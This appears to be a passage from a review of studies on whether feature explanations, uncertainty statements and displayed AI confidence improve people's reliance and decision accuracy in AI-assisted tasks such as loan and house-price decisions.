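Other studies found no such effect on reliance. In a study of house prices, *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), people who saw feature importance scores were no more likely to leave the prediction to the AI than people who saw no explanation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations made participants more confident but not more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 3.61 with the AI's prediction alone to 3.81 after they saw explanations.

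Opinion surveys can't detect these problems. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a report based on SHAP values "increases trust" in predictions about heartbeats. Greater trust would be a good result only for correct predictions. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026), 166 participants rated plain-language explanations of a fake-review classifier above highlighted words for trust and persuasiveness, among other qualities. More persuasive explanations could make it harder for people to reject the classifier's mistakes.

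### Explanations or a probability

A displayed probability seems to influence people more reliably than feature attributions do. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people decide on eight loan applications each. Participants relied significantly more on the AI when its stated confidence was high. Feature-based explanations didn't make their decisions more accurate than the other kinds of AI assistance did. Counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the outcome, improved accuracy, but participants found them harder to understand.

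Explaining an AI's uncertainty in words may add little to stating it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of an AI's uncertainty, explanations of its verdict, and no explanation. The three groups were about equally confident in their own decisions, averaging 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 on a seven-point scale. Their confidence differed by about a quarter of a point depending on whether the AI's certainty was high or low, a small but highly statistically significant effect.

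*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) tested six kinds of support for planning meals for people with diabetes, with 18 participants for each. Before any of this support appeared, participants changed 94 of their 203 initially correct answers to incorrect ones when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Seeing both the AI's confidence levels and their own then significantly improved their accuracy. The results for visual explanations are hard to use because the paper reports a significant improvement in one paragraph and none in another. The groups were also too small to show much about which kind of support is best.

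Showing a probability doesn't guarantee better decisions either. Cau and Spano describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people trusted an AI more when it was more confident, but showing its confidence didn't make their joint predictions more accurate. Showing poorly calibrated probabilities could even do harm. Explanations have not proved to be a better safeguard. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people accept more of an AI's recommendations but didn't produce better results than displaying its confidence. Another study it reviews found that explanations helped people accept correct recommendations but not reject incorrect ones.
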